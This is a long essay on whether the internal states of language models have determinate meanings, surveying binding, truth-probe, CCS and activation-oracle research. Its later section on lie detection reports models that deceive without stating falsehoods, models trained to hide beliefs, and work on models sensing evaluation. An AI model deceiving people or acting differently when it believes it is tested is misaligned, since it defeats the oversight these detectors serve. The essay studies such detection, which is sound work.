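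Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a learned step of this kind. They trained small transformers on patterns of arbitrary tokens. After an example such as "tok13 tok49 tok49", which follows the rule ABB, the model saw two new tokens and had to supply the third. The answer is the second token under ABB and the first under ABA. The model kept the new A and B tokens in separate subspaces (sets of directions) of the residual stream. Their evidence suggests that it then rotated these subspaces under one rule but not the other, which put the correct token where later layers read the answer. Those layers read it the same way under both rules, so the rotation changed the output.

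Zhang and McCoy tested whether the states of existing networks have tensor product structure. They froze each network, listed the fillers and roles in each input, and trained a separate encoder to reproduce the network's activations from that list. For small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, the network's decoder gave the right output 99.97% of the time when it received the encoder's version instead of the real state. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the encoder reproduced over 60% of the variation in the activations of three large language models, and over 90% in three models built to summarise sentences as vectors.

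These results support the structure, but they don't identify the roles. The encoder passes its tensor product through a fitted linear map, so the match holds only up to a linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation. Zhang and McCoy also labeled the subject and object by hand, and the encoder would have fitted exactly as well if they had swapped those two labels throughout.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, looked directly for a representation of who does what to whom. They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied word order and grammar so that neither alone showed who was acting. Linear probes on the residual stream at the end of the sentence classified whether a given person was the agent, the one who acts, with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy in three models. But when they trained a probe on two of the pairs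 and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the same test at the word for the person, accuracy was between 59% and 64%.

Tensor products would account for part of this failure. If d and n are the vectors for the doctor and the nurse, exchanging their roles changes the state by (d − n) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂), which depends on the people as well as the roles. We should not expect a probe fitted to that difference to work for a teacher and a student. But this predicts scores near 50%, and the observed scores were far below that. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to how they set up the probes. Whatever its cause, the high scores within a pair are not evidence that one direction stands for "agent" in every sentence.

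### What a network state has besides its numbers

The difference between tuples and learned states can be set out as an argument:

1. The items in a tuple and their order are all there is to it.
2. The items and their order do not favour one reading over its rivals.
3. So nothing about a tuple favours one reading.
4. There is more to a state of a trained network than its list of numbers. Certain inputs cause it, it has effects on later layers and on the output, and a history of training produced the weights responsible for both.
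5. These relations hold whether or not anyone has assigned a content to the state.
6. So even if the numbers favour no reading of the state, its relations might.

The third step assumes that naturalness alone can't pick out a reading, which defenders of tuples may deny. If they are right, the tuple argument fails even for tuples, so it can't be used against networks.

The conclusion is only that relations *might* favour a reading. It doesn't support intrinsic content, since everything in the fourth step is a relation. It also doesn't guarantee that a state has any content, since a chip's heat has causes and effects too. A state with content might also have several readings that fit its relations equally well. In the two-sentence example, the vector (1, 0) goes with a sentence that is true, is about Europe and agrees with most texts. More sentences would separate some of these readings, but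 the argument doesn't guarantee that only one would remain.

Causes in a network operate without a reader, since the next layer multiplies by its weights whether or not anyone has described it. These causes settle which role a given network treats as the lover's. A defender of the tuple argument could reply that causes and effects are just more items for the list, and ask what rule we should use to read ⟨(0, 1), caused by the Baghdad sentence, causes "false"⟩. Russell had this trouble with "A differs from B". But only a description of a cause needs a reader, and the reply confuses the description with the cause. Causes don't settle everything about content, because the process ends with a printed word such as "Jason", and a word needs a meaning too.

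### Experiments on binding

Researchers have studied how language models keep track of which things go together, which they call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. They proposed that the model adds a tag to the vector for each name and each country:

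- Alice's vector = a part for "Alice" + name tag 0
- France's vector = a part for "France" + country tag 0
- Bob's vector = a part for "Bob" + name tag 1
- Thailand's vector = a part for "Thailand" + country tag 1

The model would answer a question about Alice by finding the country whose tag matches hers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by estimating the average difference between tag 0 and tag 1 from 500 samples. They added that difference to one vector and subtracted it from the other, which should swap the tags without changing the names or countries. The table shows the proportion of answers that still matched the original text.

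| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the country tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the name tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row of the table resembles the rotation argument. Both of Alice's tags have changed, and the answers are still right because the model only needs the tags to match. The tags work like cloakroom tickets, where the number 41 links a coat to its owner without describing the coat.

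The tags were fairly general. With three people in the text, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from a task with longer, biographical descriptions gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt say that the model "believes" a text when its answers fit the text, but they explain in a footnote that this is shorthand and not a claim that models have beliefs like ours.

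Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to decode whole propositions. A text saying that Greg lives in Italy should yield LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Their method has three steps:

1. Separate linear probes look at each word's activation vector for a name, a country, an occupation or a food.
2. A measure of similarity, calculated in 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions, matches each country, occupation or food with the name whose tag is closest.
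3. The type of the matched item supplies the relation. A country always gives LivesIn, an occupation WorksAs and a food LikesToEat.

Each text described two people with six propositions. The probes recovered all six for 97% of the simple template texts on which the researchers had trained them, 55% of texts rewritten as short stories, and 26% of those stories in Spanish. Errors were often partial. On a measure of overlap between the recovered and correct propositions, where 1 is a perfect match, the probes scored 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish versions. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the simple texts, the model's answers to questions gave all six propositions correctly only 7% of the time, but the probes still recovered all six 98% of the time.

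The researchers in this experiment found the link between Greg and Italy in the model's activations, but they supplied "lives in" themselves. If a text said that Greg had fled Italy and the model bound the two words together, the method would still return LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Feng and colleagues are open about this. They restricted their texts to three relations, each with its own type of item, and sometimes shorten the proposition to (Carol, Italy). A pair like that has no truth condition until someone supplies the relation. The researchers didn't probe for the relation, so the model may still represent it.

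Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which each person or object has several relations. One example is "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by a similar sentence about Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, they found a grid with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Berlin is in the cell for the second person and the second relation. When they shifted an activation one step along the relation direction, the model became less likely to give the original answer and more likely to give the one for the next relation.

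However, the relation number comes from the order of mention, so it doesn't identify the relation. The second relation is residence in Sean's text, but place of design in another text about furniture and brushes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this reliance on order, independent of content, as a common finding. To know that "second relation" means residence here, we have to trace the number back to the words "resides in", so we again rely on a relation to something outside the vector.

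Order is also only part of how models bind. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that some earlier studies used only two or three pairs, and they tested nine models on longer lists. Their method shows how an experiment can separate readings that agree on ordinary inputs. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. A different text says that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second text, copied its last activation vector into the run on the first, and looked at the answer:

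- "Jam" would mean that the vector carried a position, since Ann comes second in her own text and Joe comes second in the first.
- "Ale" would mean that it carried the name Ann.
- "Pie" would mean that it carried a pointer to the answer itself.

The network used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups of three linked items in the text, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A model combining the three mechanisms predicted the network's output probabilities with 95% agreement. A researcher who had tested only short lists might well have interpreted the vector as a position, and would have been wrong about long ones. An interpreter can make that kind of mistake only if some fact about the network doesn't depend on what the interpreter decides.

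*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to follow the contents of several boxes as objects moved between them, and found that Llama 3.1 70B did not consistently store the full current state of the boxes at the last token. An interpreter who takes one vector to express everything the text has established would therefore be wrong about that model.

### Does stipulation return through training?

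Nobody assigns meanings to a network's internal states, but people do choose the training data, the labels and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. A critic could say that people still stipulate the meanings, just at an earlier stage. If engineers train a network to tell cats from dogs, perhaps its states are about cats only because of what the engineers wanted, as a red light means "stop" only because people decided it would.

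In philosophers' terms, the question is whether the content is derived, like the red light's, or original. "Original" is John Haugeland's term for content that doesn't come from anyone else's content. John Searle argued that thoughts have such content and computer programs don't. He called it "intrinsic", and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) follows him when it contrasts a thought, which is meaningful to the person thinking it, with meanings that outside users attribute to a system. Searle's word can mislead, because original content can still depend on how a state relates to other things. If a state of a frog's brain represents flies because of how frogs evolved, its content depends on that history, but nobody assigned it.

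Fred Dretske argued that a fuel gauge has the job of indicating how much fuel is left because we gave it that job, whereas some animal states acquire such a job through evolution or learning, without anyone intending it. Whether training a network is more like fitting a gauge or more like an animal's learning depends on how much the people who train it decide.

Engineers decide what some parts of a network mean. In a photograph classifier, the third output might mean "cat" because an engineer wrote "3 = cat" in a list. She could have used the seventh output instead, and she can still change the assignment by editing the list. No such list exists for the directions in the middle of the network. The engineer can be mistaken about what one of them does, and correcting her notes won't change what it does. Feng and Steinhardt had to run experiments to discover the binding tags, which the people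 who trained LLaMA had not put there on purpose. Choosing a training process influences what a network represents but doesn't assign meanings to its states, just as a teacher who picks a textbook influences what her pupils believe but doesn't decide what their thoughts are about.

Li and Webb's experiments show that networks trained on the same patterns with the same loss function can represent them differently. They trained networks on the ABA and ABB patterns but varied the data. In one version any token could play the part of A or B, while in another each token only ever played one of them. Networks trained either way solved new problems of the kind they had trained on almost perfectly. To test whether a network used an abstract representation of A and B, the researchers replaced the activation for one part with the average activation for the other. This switched the answer to that of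 the opposite rule in 98% of cases for networks trained on the flexible tokens and in almost none for networks trained on the fixed ones. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two also raised the share of switched answers from 5% to 95%.

The researchers gave all these networks the same kind of task, and success at it didn't determine what the networks would use internally. The choice of data made the difference, so the critic is right that human choices affect what internal states represent. But these choices caused the result without stipulating it. Li and Webb had to measure it, and they call it surprising that even networks without a transformer's architecture developed the same mechanism.

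The line between stipulated and learned states isn't always sharp. Zhang and McCoy trained some sparse autoencoders, tools that break activation vectors down into simpler features, with an extra penalty that pushed each feature to match a concept chosen in advance, such as "actor" in the subject position. That is close to assigning a meaning, but training could have failed, so the researchers had to check the result afterwards. In 97% to almost 100% of comparisons, depending on the model, the chosen feature was more active when its concept was present.

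The critic has a better case about words. A language model's inputs and outputs are tokens, and "Italy" means a country only because people use it that way. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes a hypothetical model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model could become very good at predicting the next word and might well develop binding tags, grids and rotations like those in real models. So facts about the network and its success at prediction can't be what connects a state to the country Italy.

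Real training text is connected to Italy through the people who wrote it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts that this gives models an indirect causal link to the world, but denies that the link guarantees that their states refer to anything. A theory of content would have to specify whether a network can inherit meaning from human language in this way. Some writers think it doesn't matter where the meaning originally came from, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived content for both brains and machines.

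Even if the critic is right that any content in a language model's states derives from human speakers, the speakers who gave "Italy" its meaning are not the researchers who interpret the network. If a state gets its content through its links with that word, a researcher who says the state is about Peru is mistaken.

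## What does the interpreter choose when training a truth probe?

Anyone who builds a truth probe has to make several decisions before it produces a useful score, even though she may be unable to decide what the network's states represent. She chooses the statements, their labels, the layer and token that supply the activation vectors, the kind of probe, and the objective that training minimises. She also decides which end of the scale counts as "true" and where to put the cut-off. Changing one of these decisions may lead her to a different direction in the network, or it may change only how she describes the same direction.

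### Statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built early truth probes from 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B with similar success. They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", as they describe in a shorter account, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%, but five of the six probes scored lower.

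A score below 50% suggests that a probe was responding to "earth", "orbit" and "sun" much as it would have without the "not". A probe for "true and contains no negation" would have marked every negated statement false and scored about 50%. To do worse, a probe has to score many false negations high. Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, along with the original version of every test statement, but the new probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts.

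More varied statements would probably produce better probes, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. But a researcher can only use statements she can confidently label true or false, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could match truth almost perfectly on the remaining statements, including "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that better data can eliminate some of these properties but not all, because people can't reliably label the statements that would distinguish the rest from truth.

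### Labels

Suppose that the readings "true" and "widely asserted" agree on 95 of 100 test statements. A researcher can measure the accuracy of one probe against either set of labels. On the 95 agreed statements, the probe is right by both sets or wrong by both, so only the five disputed statements can make the accuracies differ. If the probe matches "true" on k of those five, it matches "widely asserted" on the other 5 − k, and the difference is

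k/100 − (5 − k)/100 = (2k − 5)/100

The two scores can differ by at most 5 percentage points. A probe that gets 90 of the agreed statements right and matches "true" on four of the disputed ones scores 94% for truth and 91% for wide assertion. Those 3 points are weak evidence, since a probe that responded to the disputed statements at random would match "true" on at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Testing another thousand uncontroversial statements would shrink the largest possible difference to less than half a point. The researcher needs more disputed statements, which are the hardest to label.

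Researchers can also label something other than truth. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes in Llama-3.1-8B that were trained on tokens labelled as likely or unlikely according to the model's own predictions, then tested on true and false statements. Probes built from "centroids", which summarise what part of a layer does to its input, transferred to this test better than probes built from activations. The paper presents this as evidence that centroids capture the model's production of truthful statements. Someone who saw only a probe's good score on true and false statements could not tell that it had been trained on labels for likelihood.

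### Layer and token

To probe a whole sentence, researchers usually take the vector at its last token, but choosing the layer is harder. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative facts at every layer and tested them on the negated versions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative facts, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated facts was about 0, so almost every true negation scored lower than almost every false one. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled negation well. A researcher who chose layer 6 because its probe did well on affirmative facts would therefore have a probe that ranks negated facts backwards.

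Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a case where this choice affects what we would say the model knows. They tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by putting absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer.

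| Source of the answer | Accuracy without the absurd answers | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| Probe on the encoder | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Probe on the decoder | 81.0% | 73.5% |

From the encoder alone, we might conclude that the model still knew the answers and wasn't giving them. From the decoder alone, we might conclude that some of the knowledge had gone. Both probes could be right about the states they measure. (Burns and colleagues add that sensible answers before the question had similar effects, so the unusual format may have confused the model more than the falsehoods did.)

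### Kind of probe

Azaria and Mitchell's probes were small neural networks with several layers. Such a probe doesn't have a single probe direction, and it can perform computations that the network under study has not performed.

Suppose an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and the second is 1 if the sentence contains "not".

| Sentence | Vector | True? |
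|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | (1, 1) | No |
| Baghdad is in China | (0, 0) | No |
| Baghdad is not in China | (0, 1) | Yes |

No linear probe can classify these four vectors correctly, because no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (1, 1) and (0, 0). A probe with one hidden layer can do it easily. Its perfect score would show that the network holds both values needed for the answer, but the probe itself would have combined them.

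Linear probes are also more flexible than they look. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any assignment of "true" and "false" to as many as 4,097 vectors, unless the vectors have a special arrangement, such as three on one line. A perfect score on the training statements is therefore little evidence that a probe tracks truth, and researchers have to test it on statements they held back.

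In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure a probe's own contribution. Their control tasks give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. If two probes score 95% on a real task, but one scores 60% on the control task and the other 90%, their selectivities are 35 and 5 points. We should be more suspicious of the second probe, since it could have memorised much of the real task too.

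For truth probes, a comparable control would give each city a random label and apply it to every sentence about that city. This would expose a probe that had memorised cities. It would not show whether a probe tracks "true" or "widely asserted", because neither property is random and a selective probe could track either.

### Training without labels

Labels record what people think is true. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that could go beyond this, so they designed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without any labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has four steps:

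1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the network and store the activation vectors.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ and the "No" text a probability p⁻, so as to minimise the average over all pairs of

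L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
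| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers to the question about cats but have the same loss. A probe that gets every question right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong.

### Sign and threshold

Because the loss doesn't determine which answers are "yes", Burns and colleagues calculated each probe's accuracy on the test questions under both possible assignments of "yes" and "no", and reported the higher figure. This reintroduces labels, but only to choose between the two assignments. It also means a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

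They suggest fixing the sign without labels by using "and". If the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Baghdad is in China" in different groups, one is true and the other false. "Paris is in France and Baghdad is in China" must then be false, so its group is the false one. This works only because "and" already has its ordinary meaning. Someone who swapped "true" and "false" and also took "and" to mean "or" would find no inconsistency, just as a set of possible worlds can be read in reverse. But the sentences are in English, and she can't change what English speakers mean by "and".

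The threshold, the score above which a statement counts as true, can matter as much as the method. Across five models, the models' own answers were correct 62.8% of the time. When Burns and colleagues moved the threshold so that the two answers came up equally often, accuracy rose to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Moving the threshold therefore improved accuracy slightly more than then switching to CCS. An even split suited these data because the researchers had balanced the correct answers, but it could be a bad choice for other data.

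A probability of 0.99 from a CCS probe also doesn't mean the model is 99% sure. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the loss rewards extreme values regardless of how confident the model is. Moving a pair from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.99, 0.01) reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001.

### Many features satisfy the same constraints

CCS was attractive because Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that this consistency alone can't pick out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with the feature, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every question without it. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always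 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

A second theorem shows that, for any CCS probe and any other way of sorting the questions, a new probe can be constructed that sorts them that way and has the same loss. The proof needs a small correction to the loss, because the original version slightly favours low probabilities. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05, but swapping true and false gives (0.1, 0.8), which has a loss of 0.02. The corrected confidence term also takes into account how close the probabilities are to 1, so such pairs have the same loss.

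Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems show only that rival probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. So they also ran experiments, mostly on a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

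In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer for texts about companies and the correct answer for other topics. The probes differed only in the random numbers their training started from, so here the result depended on something nobody had deliberately chosen. Two simpler unsupervised methods kept their high accuracy on this test, and so did all the methods on a model trained to follow instructions.

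The wording of the prompt also mattered. On questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved accuracy in Chinchilla, though the effect was less consistent in other models. Farquhar and colleagues found no principled reason to prefer one prompt over another.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B. The probes consistently achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Since 50% was the lowest possible score, the method had found almost nothing related to truth.

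Farquhar and colleagues doubt that requiring more than consistency under negation would be enough to identify a model's knowledge. They argue that it is useful for a language model to represent what various people believe, including political groups and famous individuals. The beliefs of a reasonably consistent person satisfy the same logical constraints as knowledge. Collin Burns has suggested that so few features may satisfy these constraints that researchers could list them and identify the model's own view, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that once step 3 has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

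This criticism is mainly about which direction a method finds. In the banana experiment, the activations varied with both the added word and the review's verdict. CCS often found the direction for the added word instead of the one for the verdict, but that doesn't make "positive review" an equally good reading of the direction that separates "Banana" from "Shed". The result is evidence against the method, but it doesn't settle whether the facts support one reading of a direction over another.

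### Probes on random networks

A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The scientists had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a hundred tests should produce about five false alarms.

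The paper recommends a comparison with networks that have the same architecture but random weights. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a cheap test can reach the usual 5% standard.

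The researchers tried this with 100 random versions of BERT, an older language model, training probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. A probe can work on a random network because the network still gives different vectors to different words, so the probe can learn from its labels that "dreadful" goes with bad reviews.

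The result was more favourable when the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small model. This time the baseline kept the learned vectors for individual words and randomised only the layers that followed. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the randomised layers, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. The researcher therefore has to choose a baseline as well as a probe. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all, and keeping the word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything.

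### Estimation error and mismatched claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes several ways an interpretation can go wrong. One is estimation error, or variation due to a limited sample, random starting values or arbitrary settings. If a truth probe gets 90% of 400 test statements right, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 40,000 statements, it would be about 0.3 points.

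Another is a mismatch between what the researcher measures and what she claims. In the paper's example, a researcher shows that a linear probe can recover a concept and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Extra data can't fix this mismatch. After 40,000 statements, the researcher would know precisely how often the probe agrees with the labels but would have no new reason to think that the direction represents truth.

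The paper regards as deeper a third problem, that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well. Farquhar and colleagues proved this about the CCS loss. The paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure error. These choices depend on the researchers' purposes, and the paper denies that a network has a single correct explanation independent of them. But once researchers have made these choices, how well each explanation does is objective.

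This division of labour is sensible for probe accuracy, but it settles less about what a direction represents. Suppose a researcher allows only linear probes at layer 15 and measures error against labels for truth. The facts then determine which direction predicts the labels best, regardless of which answer she prefers. But labels for whether a statement is widely asserted might lead to almost the same direction. That direction would predict both sets of labels well, and we still wouldn't know what it represents.

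### Lie detection in 2026

Recent work has made the choice of labels more explicit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes lie detectors that use a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The researchers also tested their probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data.

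On this definition, a misleading reply that contains nothing false is not a lie. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Even a perfect truth probe would detect no falsehood in such a reply. A detector trained on labels for "misleading" might detect a different property.

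A test of lie detection needs models that actually believe the opposite of what they say, and Cooney (2026) addressed this more basic problem in *Did you lie?*. He trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and in their behaviour on new tasks. He then compared four detectors: two activation probes, one detector that used the model's output probabilities, and another language model that judged the written reasoning.

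When prompts told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 specially trained models, the two probes and the probability method did much worse, but the judge of written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Cooney warns that this score is partly a result of how he verified the beliefs, since he favoured beliefs visible in the written reasoning. A decision about what counts as evidence of belief can therefore favour one detector before the test begins. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

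### Asking another model

A newer method replaces the probe with a language model that answers questions about activations in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a general version of this method. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to take activation vectors as input along with text. A researcher inserts the vectors and asks any question about them. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never state. In another, it had to detect that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned. The oracle's own training had included no activations from models fine-tuned in these ways.

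Most of the interpreter's choices in training a truth probe have a counterpart here, even though nobody has to decide in advance to look for truth and the answer is an English sentence, which has a truth condition.

| Choice in a truth probe | Counterpart in an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Statements | The texts that supply the training activations |
| Labels | The questions and answers used in training |
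| Layer and token | The layers and tokens that supply the vectors |
| Kind of probe | An adapted copy of the model under study |
| Training objective | Predicting the expected answer |
| Sign and threshold | The wording of the question, the order of the options and the scoring of the reply |

The last row matters a good deal in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an oracle that received activations from another model and the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers put the two options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes last. They also tried the question with and without an instruction to answer in one of those two words, took activations from three depths, and compared how strongly the oracle favoured each word. Averaging over the two orders removes the arbitrary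 effect of order, but the researchers still built into the question the assumption that the model has a belief on the matter.

The oracle can also produce a good answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. If the text mentioned a test, the oracle could reply that the model believes it is being tested, but this would reveal nothing about how the model interpreted the text. The secret-word test offers some protection because the word never appears in the text, but the oracle might still guess it from the hints. The paper also reports that current oracles invent things, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. It recommends better conversational training data and vectors from several layers, both of which are further choices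 for the interpreter.

An activation oracle's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

English speakers give an oracle's sentence its truth condition. Training examples connect the sentence to the activation, and many of these examples pair activations with questions and answers that someone selected. Suppose one oracle outputs "the model believes this sentence" and another, trained on different examples, outputs "the model finds this sentence familiar" for the same activations. If both predict every test answer equally well, we can't use a third oracle to decide which description is right. We would have to look at what the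 model does with the activation, for example by changing the activation and seeing what happens.

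## Do causal tests leave only one reading?

In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's activations during a run to see whether the output changes. This can show that later layers use those activations, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But an intervention supports a reading only if we have a rule linking activations to contents. If researchers could always find a rule that made the experiment succeed, success would not favour one reading over another.

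### Rocks, walls and bare structure

Philosophers first had this worry about computers. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program that takes no input and has finitely many states. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. The rock's physical state changes slightly each second, from r₁ to r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B as well. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the right form. If they are right, we learn nothing about an object from the fact that it runs a certain program.

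The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied that we can find any structure we like in a set with enough members. For example, given three stones a, b and c, the pairs ⟨a, b⟩, ⟨b, c⟩ and ⟨a, c⟩ make up a relation with the same structure as "is older than" among three sisters. Any three things have a relation like that, so knowing that one exists tells us only how many things there are. Likewise, finding a relation among a network's activation vectors that matches the distances between cities is informative only if something singles out that relation.

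The standard reply is that a mapping must respect causes and counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. A computer in state A would still have gone on to B if it had reached A by a different route. Putnam's mapping covers only the four states that the rock actually went through. Chalmers pointed out in 1996 that a rock with a reliable clock and a dial inside it could meet this requirement for programs without inputs, so he also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. A similar reply to Newman's objection is to count only relations that make a causal difference.

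Researchers can check these requirements more easily in a neural network than in a rock or a brain, because they can rerun the network with any state changed.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted philosophical conditions into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a sentence is true, if

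- the activations carry information about the property;
- the network uses that information to perform its task; and
- the activations could misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a complete definition.

A successful probe is enough to show that the activations contain information about the property it predicts. If half the test sentences are true, a person who hasn't seen the activations lacks one bit of information about whether each sentence is true. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations supply at least 0.8 of that bit.

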